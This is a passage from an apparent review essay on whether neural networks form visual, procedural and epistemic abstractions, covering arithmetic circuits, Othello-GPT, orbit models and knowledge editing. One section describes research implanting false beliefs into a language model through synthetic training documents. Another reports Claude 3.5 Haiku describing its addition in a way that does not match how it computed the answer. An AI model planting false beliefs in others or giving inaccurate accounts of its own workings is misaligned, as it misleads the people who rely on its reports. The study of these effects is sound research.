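The replacement features for "synonym" and "hot" came from English prompts, but they worked in all three languages. This is some of the clearest evidence that a language model can recombine an operation with different operands, though it isn't perfectly clean. The synonym features had to be about six times as active as in their original prompt, and English acted as a default language. The antonym features worked partly by changing what attention heads attended to, which the method could not trace.

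These experiments show that a model can represent which operation to perform without tying it to a particular word, but not how the model performs it. Todd and colleagues say that a function vector triggers a procedure rather than carrying it out. The procedure for opposites could be a list of memorised pairs, since no general formula gives "large" as the opposite of "small". The ABA rule is different because the tokens are random, so there is nothing to memorise. Arithmetic is a better test of how a network performs an operation, because the network could calculate the answers with a formula or memorise them.

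### Addition by rotation

One of the best-understood exact algorithms in a network belongs to the small transformer that learned addition modulo 113. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what it does with two numbers, a and b. It represents each number as an angle, w × a or w × b, where

w = 2πk / 113

and k is a whole number called the frequency. The network stores the cosine and sine of each angle. It can then find those of the combined angle from standard identities:

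cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

The wrapping-round needs no extra step, because adding 113 to a number turns its angle through exactly k full circles and leaves the cosine and sine unchanged. Finally, the network scores every possible answer c:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

This score reaches its maximum, 1, when c is the correct answer.

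A single frequency would separate the answers poorly. At k = 14, an answer that is 8 too high scores 0.998, because 14 × 8 = 112 is only one step short of a full circle of 113. At k = 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.99. The network adds up the scores from five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). With equal weights, the correct answer totals 5 and the wrong one about 1.4.

Nanda and colleagues confirmed this account by removing frequencies from the network's output. Removing any one of the five made the loss much worse, whereas removing everything except the five reduced it by 70 per cent. They also used the frequencies to track how the algorithm developed. It formed between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the training sums. Accuracy on new sums jumped only afterwards, thousands of passes after the algorithm began to form. The jump came as the network shed its memorised answers under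 weight decay, which penalises large weights during training.

The network trained on only 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs, so the operation it learned extends well beyond its training examples. But "any value" here means any number from 0 to 112. The network has learned a separate representation of each of these numbers and has none for 113. Rotation is also not the only exact method that networks learn for this task. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) cites earlier work which found that transformers use either a "Clock" algorithm, which resembles reading a clock face, or a less familiar one called "Pizza".

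### Arithmetic by many narrow rules

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) reports a much less tidy result in models trained on ordinary text. It studied how Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J answer short problems such as 226 − 68 in a single step.

In Llama3-8B, about 200 neurons in each of the middle and later layers, roughly 1.5 per cent of each layer's neurons, were enough to reproduce most of the model's performance on each type of problem. Most of these neurons responded to a simple numerical pattern, and an automatic procedure matched 91 per cent of the neurons to such patterns. One was active when the result of a subtraction lay between 150 and 180, and it made all the answers in that range more likely. Others responded when the first number was even and passed this information on to later layers.

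Many neurons jointly determine each answer. For 226 − 68, each of them raises the score of 158 a little, and together they raise it above the alternatives. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". Similarly, Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two-digit numbers by combining a rough estimate of the total with an exact last digit.

If this account is right, removing the neurons for one pattern should mainly affect the problems that fit it. It did, but accuracy on those problems fell by only about 29 points from an average of 95 per cent, because other heuristics still supported the correct answer. Removing neurons from several heuristics that applied to the same problem lowered accuracy much more. Problems the models got wrong had more relevant neurons than problems they got right, so the mistakes did not come from a shortage of heuristics. In the problems they got wrong, the relevant neurons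 gave the correct answer slightly less support in total.

The result covers only these models and answers produced in one step. The models process numbers up to a certain size as single tokens (up to 1,000 in Llama3-8B), so their input isn't split into the digits that people use in written addition. As Nikankin and colleagues note, a model that processes one digit at a time might work differently. A model that writes out each step of a sum can also follow an algorithm that it couldn't complete in a single step.

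### When do heuristics amount to a procedure?

A set of heuristics can give exact answers. Suppose one rule favours answers from 150 to 159 and another favours answers ending in 8. Only 158 fits both rules. A hundred rules for ranges of ten and ten rules for last digits could single out any whole number from 0 to 999. If the rules always responded correctly, no test within that range could distinguish them from subtraction.

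The heuristics are also more abstract than the name suggests. A neuron that responds whenever a result lies between 150 and 180 groups thousands of different problems by one shared property, and detecting that property takes some rough subtraction. The rotation algorithm also works by voting, since each of its five frequencies leaves several answers nearly tied and only their total separates them. It would therefore be wrong to say that one network calculates and the other only matches patterns.

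The two mechanisms differ in how uniformly their parts apply. Each frequency contributes to every sum through the same formula, so removing one weakens the scores for all sums, whereas a heuristic contributes mainly to the problems that fit its pattern. Researchers could therefore try to distinguish them by removing a part and checking which problems are affected. They could also test the system outside the range it was trained on, because a set of narrow rules has to grow with the range of problems, while a general procedure can stay the same and run for longer.

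Researchers usually run this test with longer inputs. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) notes that larger models and more training examples often do little to help a transformer handle inputs longer than those it was trained on. The outcome presumably depends on which method the network has learned, and one experiment shows how much two successful methods can differ.

In *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers with two attention layers to sort lists of 16 numbers. All reached perfect accuracy. But when the researchers removed the second attention layer, some networks still sorted perfectly and others got every list wrong. The two groups had seen the same data in the same order and differed only in their random starting weights, so varied data alone does not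 determine which mechanism a network learns. On longer lists, the networks that needed both layers remained almost perfect, while those that used only one were less accurate.

The gaps between numbers explain this. When a longer list draws its numbers from the same range, neighbouring values lie closer together. The one-layer networks spread their attention over several nearby candidates and then picked one, which worked as long as the candidates were far enough apart. They failed even on short lists of consecutive numbers, though such lists hardly ever came up in training. In the other networks, the first layer mostly handled small gaps and the second mostly larger ones. The first layer also seems to have narrowed the range the second had to search.

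The one-layer method therefore worked only when the numbers were not too close together. This hidden condition makes it a heuristic in the relevant sense, although it was a single mechanism and sorted every ordinary list correctly. A method's complexity also doesn't show whether it is a heuristic. When Gatmiry and colleagues trained networks to find the smallest number in a list, the simpler method worked better on longer lists.

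A network can generalise exactly to inputs of any length, at least when engineers build in part of the procedure. In *Universal Transformers for Circuit Computations*, Ito, Puri and colleagues (2026) designed a transformer with only 280 adjustable parameters to evaluate logical expressions. On each pass, it replaces the innermost brackets with their value. For example, ((true and false) or true) becomes (false or true), and then true. Training on expressions one or two levels deep was enough to make the parameters exact, so the network can evaluate expressions of any length. The network learned what "and" and "or" do, but its designers built in the repeated simplification.

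A failure on longer inputs is harder to interpret than a success. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) uses longer inputs to test whether a network has learned the structure of a task, but notes that the results depend strongly on how the network encodes position. A model may also lose track of its bindings, as people do when they add long numbers in their heads. To distinguish these explanations, a researcher could supply the correct intermediate results and ask for only the next step. A model that gets each step right but fails on the whole calculation has probably learned the operation but loses values or its place along the way.

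## Whether networks represent what is the case in general terms

Epistemic abstraction concerns general claims, such as Newton's law of gravitation. According to this law, two bodies attract each other with a force

F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Someone who accepts the law can work out a planet's orbit, but can also answer questions that have nothing to do with orbits, such as how much an astronaut weighs on the Moon. If a planet keeps straying from its predicted path, the same person has reason to doubt the law or to look for an unseen body. Evidence of epistemic abstraction in a network would be something similar: a general claim that supports many inferences, answers questions the network didn't learn it for, and changes when the evidence does.

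Johannes Kepler's earlier rule, that each planet moves in an ellipse with the Sun at one focus, is also general. It predicts positions very well but doesn't give the forces on the planets. A network could likewise learn something true and general that is too narrow to answer a researcher's question.

### A board state from a list of moves

Othello is a two-player game on an eight-by-eight board. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs against another disc of the player's own colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. The legal moves therefore depend on the colours of the discs on the board, but a written record of a game lists only the squares the players chose.

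Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, to continue such records. Each square was a token, and nothing in the data indicated that the squares form a grid or that discs have colours. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, the network's top prediction was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93.29 per cent before training. Memorisation can't explain this, because another copy, trained without any games that began with one of the four possible opening moves, still had an error rate of only 0.02 per cent.

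The team then used probes to read the state of each square (black, white or empty) from the activations. Linear probes got at least 20 per cent of squares wrong, not much better than the roughly 27 per cent for a network with random weights. More flexible probes got as few as 1.7 per cent wrong, compared with about 26 per cent for the random network. As Goldstein and Levinstein point out, a flexible enough probe might learn the rules of Othello and compute the board from information about the moves in the activations. But the random network's activations also carry information about the moves, and the probes still did poorly on them, which makes that explanation less likely.

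Interventions gave stronger evidence. The researchers picked a square and adjusted the activations by gradient descent until the probe's output for that square changed. They repeated this in each later layer, because the network partly restored the original state. They compared the network's top predictions with the moves that would be legal on the altered board. In 1,000 positions that could occur in a real game, the predictions contained 0.12 errors on average, compared with 2.68 for the predictions made before the intervention. Another 1,000 positions could not be reached in any legal game, so the network can't have learned their legal moves from examples of those positions. For these, the averages were 0.06 and 2.59.

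The linear probes had failed because they looked for the wrong variable. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the network records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent, and that linear probes can read this. Suppose the owner is +1 for the player about to move and −1 for the opponent, and the turn is +1 for black and −1 for white. Then

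colour = owner × turn,

where +1 means black. A linear probe can add these two numbers but can't multiply them, so it can't recover the colour.

The board state is an abstraction, because different orders of moves can lead to the same board, but it is still a particular fact about one game. The general claim would be that a trapped line changes colour wherever it is on the board.

### Many local rules

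Later researchers traced how individual neurons contribute to the board state, and found little sign of that general claim. One neuron responds when a player has just placed a disc on A4 and there are already discs on B4 and C4. It pushes the network's record of B4, C4 and D4 towards the colour of the disc on A4. This is only roughly right, because the response does not depend on the colours of the discs already there, and later layers have to correct the mistakes. The rule applies only to that part of the board. The researchers thought the network most likely has a large collection of such rules, though they could not rule out a more compact algorithm working alongside them.

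A person can keep track of an Othello board by updating it after every move, but the transformer's design makes this difficult for the network. The network finishes computing the board state for each move in its later layers, and its earlier layers can't access that state when they process the next move. It therefore has to work out much of the board again after each move.

These findings suggest that the network's knowledge of the rules is tacit in Dennett's sense, with no single state that represents them. They don't undermine the evidence for a board state, since a state can represent the board whether one rule or many produced it.

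### What a network carries over to a new task

Interventions show that Othello-GPT uses its representation of the board to predict moves, but not that it would use it for anything else. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test for this, called the inductive-bias probe. A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to generalise in some ways rather than others when the examples fit several. If a network has learned a world model, it should tend to generalise in ways that depend on the state of that world.

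One of their test worlds is a corridor with up to five positions. The network first trains on sequences of steps (left, right or stay) that start at position 1. The researchers then assign each position a 0 or a 1 at random, fine-tune the network on 100 sequences labelled with the digit of their final position, and have it label others. They repeat this with 100 random assignments. "Right, right, left" and "right, stay, stay" both end at position 2, so a network that generalises by position should always give them the same label. "Right, right, stay" ends at position 3, so its label should differ from theirs in about half of the assignments.

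This gives two scores, one for treating sequences with the same state alike and one for distinguishing sequences with different states. On both, 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative:

| Network | Same state treated alike | Different states distinguished |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, five-position corridor | 0.48 | 0.68 |
| LSTM (an older recurrent design), same corridor | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| Transformer, Othello | 0.70 | 0.62 |
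| Transformer, Othello, without earlier training on games | 0.71 | 0.84 |

The corridor transformer's top prediction was always a legal step, but its new labels often didn't follow position. In Othello, training on games made the transformer no better at treating identical boards alike and worse at telling different boards apart. It was most likely to confuse boards that had the same legal moves (a score of 0.46, compared with 0.63 for boards with different legal moves). This makes sense, because a network that only has to predict legal moves hardly needs to separate such boards.

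The Othello scores are limited evidence because they come from the first ten moves of the game, in sequences that were all rearrangements of one another. In other tests by Vafa and colleagues, training on games helped a great deal. When the transformer had to learn whether black or white had more discs, its accuracy was 95.6 per cent with earlier training on games and 75.4 per cent without. Othello-GPT's board state therefore seems useful for answering new questions, even though the network doesn't rely on the board alone to generalise from few examples.

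### Accurate orbits and wrong forces

The same team applied the probe to a model of planetary motion. They trained a 109-million-parameter transformer on ten million simulated solar systems to predict each planet's next position. Its predictions were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999. They then fine-tuned copies of it on 100 small datasets whose target values were simple functions of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The fine-tuned copies often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar states.

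The network also failed to learn forces. The researchers gave it 1 per cent of the true forces on the planets in our solar system, and its predictions for the rest were poor. In a larger test with thousands of simulated systems, they used symbolic regression, a search for the formula that best fits a set of numbers, to find the law implied by the network's predictions. Five samples produced five different formulas, including one in which the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)) and so didn't depend on distance. When the predictions came from a very simple predictor with access to the true state, the search found Newton's law all five times.

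The larger test was demanding. A planet's own mass hardly affects its orbit, so no network could infer that mass from positions alone. The researchers therefore included two true forces from each test system in the training data, and the network had to remember, for each of a thousand systems, what those forces implied. This difficulty can't explain the poor results in our own solar system, where the researchers had rescaled the forces so that the largest in each sequence was 1.

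They also ran a small test on three large models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each of five solar systems, a model received 450 positions and the size of the force at ten of them, and had to predict the size of the force at the rest. The prompt didn't mention that the numbers were forces. Most of the predictions were poor. These models can state Newton's law, so they probably failed to recognise that it applied.

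### Ellipses or forces

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, argue that the orbit network failed partly because of how it received positions. Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin its own token. Before training, the network represents neighbouring bins as no more alike than distant ones. Even after training, a linear probe on these tokens explained only 86 per cent of the variation in position. Without accurate distances, the network can't calculate a force that depends on them.

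Liu's team therefore gave their transformers plain coordinates, adding some noise in training so that small errors would not build up. They also varied how many past positions the network could use. Two are enough for Newton's method, because over a short time step

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)².

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last adds the bend caused by gravity. A network limited to two positions has to compute something like the acceleration, while one given a hundred positions can fit an ellipse and continue along it.

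The networks seem to have done this. With two positions, linear probes recovered the force almost perfectly (R² of about 0.999) but the dimensions of the ellipse less well (about 0.9). With a hundred positions, they recovered the dimensions almost perfectly (about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). The networks that fitted ellipses also made more accurate long-range predictions.

This is good evidence that an ordinary transformer can represent forces, but it doesn't fully answer Vafa's team. In Liu's simulations the central body always has the same mass, whereas in Vafa's data the heaviest stars had ten times the mass of the lightest. Two positions reveal a planet's location and velocity but not the mass of its star, so the same restriction would not have worked on Vafa's data. Liu and colleagues also relied on probes, so they did not show that the network used the force or could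 apply it to a new task. They are also too harsh in calling the ellipse networks curve-fitters that have in effect memorised their training data. The claim that planets move in ellipses is a general truth, though it supports fewer inferences than Newton's law.

These small networks can predict almost perfectly without learning the most general law, and there is no obvious reason why size alone would change that. But the result may not carry over to large language models, because an orbit network is trained only on coordinates, whereas a language model is also trained on textbooks that explain gravity. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, mostly sets language models aside for a related reason. We have to ask first whether they understand language, and then whether that gives them an understanding of the world.

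*Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) provides more direct evidence. It tests whether models can infer a layout from the prompt, then use it in another task. Many frontier reasoning models did much better than open-weight models, especially when the layout was a simple line, but none solved the task completely. Large models can therefore have the same gap between representing a structure and using it, though the gap is smaller in the better ones.

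### What follows from an edited fact

If a model has a connected picture of the world, changing one fact should change others. Researchers test this by editing a fact in the model and asking about its consequences. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) gives the example of a model edited to replace Biden with Trump as US president. The model should then also name a different First Lady, but still give Washington as the capital and the dollar as the currency.

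Some consequences of an edit take two steps. In an example from *The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026), researchers edit a model so that the musician Prince has a new sibling. The model should then give the new person's profession when asked what Prince's sibling does, and name the new person when asked for the sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records, because Prince founded that label. Its answer about who his mother is should stay the same. Edits can also have unintended effects, since the model may store unrelated facts in overlapping ways. *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* (2026) notes that tests often miss these effects when they check only other facts about the same person or place.

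In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model treats an implanted false claim like its ordinary knowledge. They inserted 24 claims, one at a time, into the open-weight Llama 3.3 70B. One was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. They compared three methods: stating the claim in a persuasive prompt, editing specific weights, and training the model on 40,000 artificial documents, such as news articles and textbooks, that treat the claim as true.

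The researchers then set tasks that depended on the claim without mentioning it, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. Models with edited weights mostly failed these tests. Prompted models used the claim but often abandoned it when challenged. Models trained on documents used it and usually defended it, even against another model that pointed out contradictions. These models could apply the claim widely, but they may have recalled a few of its implications rather than inferred them, because the descriptions behind the documents included some implications of each claim.

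Document training worked less well for claims that conflict with basic knowledge. A model trained on documents stating that gravity follows an inverse-cube law used that law to solve physics problems and adjusted its estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. But when asked to find the errors in a text that stated the law, it correctly identified the law as false. The model had apparently kept both the false law and the correct one, and which it used depended on the question.

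Slocum and colleagues count resistance to challenge as a sign of deep belief. That is reasonable if the challenge is only pressure, but epistemic abstraction also requires a model to revise a claim when it gets good evidence against it. In one case, a reasoning model noted that 350°F was the common advice and still settled on 450°F. Longer reasoning did not reliably weaken models' commitment to the implanted claims. These results don't show that models ignore evidence, because a person who had read thousands of documents supporting 450°F might also hold out. A better test would present good and bad arguments of the same length and forcefulness, and check whether only the good ones change the model's answer.

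Networks can adjust to evidence within a single run. Suppose a coin is equally likely to be fair or to land heads three times in four. After one head, the probability that it is the biased coin is

0.75 / (0.75 + 0.5) = 0.6,

and after a second head it rises to about 0.69. Goldstein and Levinstein describe work by Shai and colleagues (2024), who trained transformers on sequences from sources with hidden states. The activations encoded the probability of each hidden state given the sequence so far, in the geometric arrangement that the mathematics predicts. This is revision on evidence in a precise sense, though it concerns which state a source is in, not whether the rules of the source are what the network has taken them to be.

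### Rules that no document states

Edited facts test whether a model draws consequences from a claim it has been given. Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model can form the claim itself. In *Connecting the Dots*, they trained GPT-3.5 on statements of the distance between known cities and a place called only "City 50337". One distance restricts the place to a circle on the globe, a second usually narrows it to two points, and a third identifies the right one. No single document identified the city, but the model could often say, without writing out any reasoning, that it was Paris, which country it was in and what people ate there.

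The evaluation questions differed in form from the training data, so the model had to connect the distances with what it already knew about Paris. In a similar experiment, the researchers trained models on the inputs and outputs of unnamed functions, such as dividing by three and rounding down. The models could often write a definition of the function and run it in reverse. Putting up to 200 of the same documents in the prompt worked less well than training on them. This suggests the models formed the claim during training rather than working it out from remembered examples when answering.

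Treutlein and colleagues call the ability unreliable. GPT-3.5 failed to learn some of the functions, though GPT-4 did better on the tasks they gave to both. The model could also already express the answers in their tests, so training may have linked "City 50337" to an existing representation of Paris. That would be a real inference, but it wouldn't require a new concept.

Models may also generalise further than the evidence warrants. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) describes earlier work in which a model trained to give 19th-century bird names began to act in other ways as if it were in the 19th century. A list of old names is weak evidence that the date has changed, although the model's behaviour isn't absurd as a guess about who would write such names. Models can also take the quality of a source into account. According to *Out-of-Context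 Abduction* (2025), they absorb more from sources that the rest of their training data supports than from sources it contradicts.

### What the 2026 proofs show

The proofs of 2026 are much stronger evidence that AI can go beyond what it has seen. On October 6, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, along with a computer-checked version. The conjecture is about puzzles where each point gets one of k colours, and each link between two points pairs every colour at one end with exactly one colour at the other. If some colouring satisfies every link, it is easy to find by choosing a colour for one point, following the links, and starting again with another colour if they conflict. The conjecture is that the problem becomes extremely hard if a few links can fail. More precisely, for any small ε and δ, there is a number of colours k for which it is NP-hard to tell puzzles where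 some colouring satisfies at least 1 − ε of the links from those where no colouring satisfies more than δ. NP-hard means at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly.

Scott Aaronson reported in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction. Nobody had proved the conjecture before, so the system can't have found the proof in its training data. The proof also has to cover infinitely many puzzles, so, like the proof by Berkeley's geometer, it can't rely on the details of any one case. A proof checker rejects any step that depends on something the theorem doesn't assume. The result is therefore general, whatever happened inside the network.

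It is less clear whether the system formed a new concept. A mathematician who invents a construction usually understands why it works and can adapt it to other problems. A system could produce the same proof by trying a huge number of combinations of known techniques and keeping the one that passes every check. Researchers could test for a concept by giving the system different problems that the construction would help solve, without mentioning it. They could also change one requirement and see whether the system changes only the parts that depend on it. Even if the system passed these tests, researchers would have to find the idea in the network's activations and intervene on it to learn the mechanism, which is much harder than changing how a network represents a square on an Othello board.

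The proofs make it hard to argue that networks can only fill in gaps between worked examples. They also limit what we can conclude about AI in general from the orbit experiment, though they don't conflict with its result, since it used a much smaller network and one kind of data.

### When to call it a belief

Goldstein and Levinstein argue that nearly every theory of belief requires some combination of internal representations and dispositions to act. To assess a model's dispositions to act, they ask whether its outputs are stable enough to be best explained by the pursuit of goals. Behaviour in games suggests that the outputs may be stable enough, but Goldstein and Levinstein regard the evidence as inconclusive.

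Slocum's experiments suggest that we should ask this about particular claims rather than whole models. The model with the false baking temperature relied on it when writing code, estimating costs and answering direct questions, so it seems fair to say the model believed it, at least in a modest sense. The model with the inverse-cube law gave conflicting answers on different tasks. If we called that a belief, we would mispredict the model's answer when it has to check a text for errors.

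Internal evidence can help, but it has limits too. Slocum's team trained probes to separate implanted falsehoods from true statements. The probes detected most of the falsehoods but not the most plausible ones. The team points out that detecting a difference doesn't prove the model disbelieves the falsehoods, because the probe might be responding to some quirk of the artificial documents.

Freeborn proposes a less demanding standard, for understanding instead of belief. A system understands some property of its subject if it has an internal model that tracks real regularities, connects reliably to the subject and supports good predictions. A regularity is real if describing it takes less information than listing the data and the description predicts better than chance. By this standard many networks understand something, but Freeborn thinks their understanding is usually fractured. It divides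 the subject differently than a scientist would and consists of pieces that work locally instead of a few principles that work everywhere. Othello-GPT fits this description well, since it represents the board accurately but uses separate rules for different squares. The Unique Games proof fits it less well, since the conjecture settles the difficulty of many problems at once, though a network with fractured internals could still produce a unified proof.

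People can learn from AI without settling any of this. Beisbart (2026), in *Epistemology of Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of AlphaFold 2, which has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins. Its record seems to justify trusting its next prediction, whether or not it has beliefs about proteins. It may also be unclear which system would have the belief. Beisbart mentions that OpenAI used 10,000 AI agents in its 2026 work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. In such a system, a general claim might guide the whole group's work without being fully represented in any one agent's activations.

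## Tests that could tell the three kinds apart

A stroke can leave one person able to understand speech but barely able to produce it, while a stroke elsewhere in the brain can leave another person speaking fluently but understanding little. Neuropsychologists call this pattern, in which each ability fails in one person and survives in the other, a double dissociation. It is their standard evidence that two abilities are at least partly separate.

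One case alone could have a simpler explanation, which is that both abilities draw on a single resource and one needs more of it. Suppose producing speech takes 60 units of that resource and understanding takes 30. Damage that leaves 40 units will stop production and spare understanding. But no amount of damage to the resource could stop understanding and spare production, so the second case rules this explanation out.

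This method suits artificial networks better than patients, because a researcher can disable one part of a network, test the network, restore the part and then disable another.

### Three changes to the grid puzzle

For each kind of abstraction, some change to the puzzle where the largest shape turns green should make that kind fail without affecting the other two.

To test visual abstraction, the experimenter keeps the example pairs the same but presents the test grid as a photograph of coloured tiles, taken at an angle. A solver with weak visual abstraction should fail, but it should still identify the rule that fits the examples. It should succeed if given a list of the shapes and their sizes instead of the photograph.

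The test for procedural abstraction applies the same rule to new items. The solver gets a list of parcels with their weights and has to do to them what was done to the shapes in the examples. A solver that has tied its routine to grids should fail, but it should still be able to outline shapes and count their cells. It should also still reject "yellow shapes turn green" when a yellow cell stays yellow, because that judgement requires no comparison of sizes. Adding more shapes would be a worse test, since a long list also strains a solver's memory.

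We can test epistemic abstraction by giving the solver an example that contradicts its rule. Suppose the rule is "the largest shape turns green", and a third pair contains a nine-cell red square that stays red and an upright five-cell bar that turns green. The rule is now false, but "the tallest shape turns green" fits all three pairs, provided the zigzag and the rectangle were the tallest shapes in the first two. A solver without epistemic abstraction will keep recolouring the largest shape, even if it can measure height and recolour the tallest shape on request.

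This last test needs two controls. In the first, the third pair looks as unusual as the contradictory one but fits the old rule. In the second, the solver sees the contradictory pair with a credible note that it contains a misprint. The solver should keep its rule in both cases. If it drops the rule, it is probably following the latest example rather than weighing evidence.

| Kind | Change that should defeat it | What should survive | Intervention that should affect it alone |
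|---|---|---|---|
| Visual | The test grid becomes a tilted photograph | Solving the puzzle from a list of shapes | Make a four-cell square register as nine cells. The solver recolours the square but states the same rule |
| Procedural | Parcels and weights replace shapes | Outlining shapes, and rejecting the rule about yellow | Replace "largest" with "smallest". The solver recolours the smallest shape but reads every size as before |
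| Epistemic | A new pair contradicts the rule | Recolouring the tallest shape on request | Replace "the pairs fit this rule" with "a pair contradicts it". The solver looks for another rule but can still carry out the old one |

The parts of this battery have been published, but nobody seems to have run them together. The procedural intervention copies the experiment in which researchers replaced "opposite" with "synonym" inside Claude 3.5 Haiku. All three interventions would also need to fail on copies of the network with random weights. The results would be nine numbers, one for the effect of each intervention on each ability. If making the square register as larger also impaired the solver's work with parcels, the "visual" intervention would have changed something that both abilities use.

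### The same puzzles as digits and as images

Beger and colleagues came closest to the change of rendering. They gave three models the same ConceptARC puzzles as digits and as images, with and without the ability to run Python code. The table shows the percentage of output grids each model got right at medium reasoning effort:

| Model | Digits | Images | Digits, with Python | Images, with Python |
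|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 77.1 | 5.6 | 75.6 | 29.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.2 | 5.2 | 55.0 | 6.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0 | 4.2 | 60.4 | 5.8 |

The models' stated rules were right more often than their grids. With images and Python, Gemini stated the intended rule on 23.5 per cent of tasks, four times as often as it produced the right grid, and Claude stated it on 14.4 per cent.

o3's accuracy fell by 46 points when images replaced digits. It stated the intended rule on 40 per cent of tasks with images and on at least 55 per cent with digits, since about 73 per cent of its correct grids came with that rule. Even if every wrong grid with digits had also come with the intended rule, the share of tasks with a correctly stated rule would have fallen by only about 40 points. The images therefore hurt o3's answers more than its grasp of the rules.

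A slightly blurred view of the puzzle would produce the same pattern as a failure of visual abstraction that left epistemic abstraction intact. One wrong cell makes a grid wrong, whereas stating a rule requires only the gist of the puzzle. The models often misjudged even the size of the grid. Images replaced both the examples and the test grid, so a model that misread the examples had little chance of finding the rule. Replacing only the test grid with an image would avoid that problem.

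Python gave o3 access to computer-vision libraries, which raised its accuracy on images from 5.6 to 29.2 per cent but did not help with digits. More reasoning effort, without Python, raised its accuracy on digits from 68.3 to 77.1 per cent but did not help with images. Each kind of help worked in only one format, as in a double dissociation. Once o3 had Python, however, more effort also raised its accuracy on images, from 18.1 to 29.2 per cent, mostly because the model ran more code. Perhaps extra reasoning had not helped with images earlier only because o3 could not extract the puzzle from the image accurately enough to reason about it.

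Researchers could run a simpler version of the rendering test by shuffling the digits that stand for colours. This doesn't change the puzzle, so a solver that represents shapes should perform almost as well as before. Beger and colleagues report preliminary signs that models have overfitted to the standard digits in the first two ARC benchmarks.

One run per puzzle is too few, whatever the change, because a difference between two single runs could easily be chance. When the team ran 48 of the puzzles three times, a model's rule received the same classification every time in only about 55 per cent of cases.

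### Where an intervention might begin

Mondorf and colleagues looked for the components of ARC-style puzzles in the activations of Qwen3.5-27B, an open-weight model. They compared a reference puzzle with two others, one that shared a particular component with it and one that did not, and checked which one's activations were closer to the reference puzzle's. If the component had no effect on the activations, the puzzle that shared it would be closer half the time.

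Early layers mostly grouped puzzles by layout, while later layers grouped them by action, such as recolouring or removing. By layer 39, the puzzle with the same action was closer 73.4 per cent of the time. Puzzles with the same action might look alike, so the team repeated the comparison using only puzzles from the same family of layouts, with similar colours, sizes and numbers of changed cells. The figure fell only to 71.6 per cent, compared with about 60 per cent when using a list of such visual features without the model.

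This suggests trying the visual intervention in early layers and the procedural one in the middle. Mondorf and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence is correlational, and propose shifting a puzzle's activation towards a different cluster to see whether the model then performs that cluster's action. Selectors such as "largest", which pick out the objects to change, reached only 57.7 per cent at layer 39, so replacing recolouring with removal may work better than replacing "largest" with "smallest".

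The team also trained a small vision transformer, VARC, which learns one list of numbers per puzzle to represent its rule. With 24 example pairs per puzzle, VARC got 77.4 per cent of new grids right, more than any of the language models did with three pairs. But the list is fixed after training, so a pair that contradicts the rule can't change it without retraining. VARC can therefore apply a rule but not revise it. A model that states the intended rule and then draws the wrong grid has the opposite problem, but because the two systems are very different, comparing them gives much weaker evidence than finding both failures in one network.

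### Adding one way and explaining another

Claude 3.5 Haiku showed a sharper contrast between doing and knowing in 2025, when Anthropic's researchers asked it how it had added 36 and 59. It had computed the rough total and the exact last digit in parallel to reach 95, but it described the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, and adding the tens.

Claude's explanation correctly describes how to add, but not what the network had just done. Claude probably learned to explain addition from people's explanations and learned to add by predicting the answers to sums, and nothing in that training required the two to match. The network also used its procedure in texts that didn't mention addition. For example, the researchers found the component for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" active in citations where the model had to predict a journal's year of publication from its volume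 number.

As a follow-up to the battery, researchers could alter the last-digit route so that Claude answers 94, then ask for an explanation again. If Claude still describes carrying the 1, its account of addition doesn't depend on the route that produced the answer. They would also need to show the reverse, that changing the account leaves the sums unchanged. These results would apply only to sums that Claude does in one step, since a model that writes out its working may carry the 1.

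### Controls with the same statistics

A solver can also fail or succeed for reasons unrelated to the three kinds. In 2022, Sreejan Kumar and colleagues compared people with networks on a game in which players uncovered the tiles of a grid to find those of one colour. A simple abstract rule generated each pattern in the first set. The researchers made a second set by training a network to predict a hidden tile from the others and then drawing new patterns from its predictions. The statistics of these patterns closely matched those of the first set, but no abstract rule had generated them.

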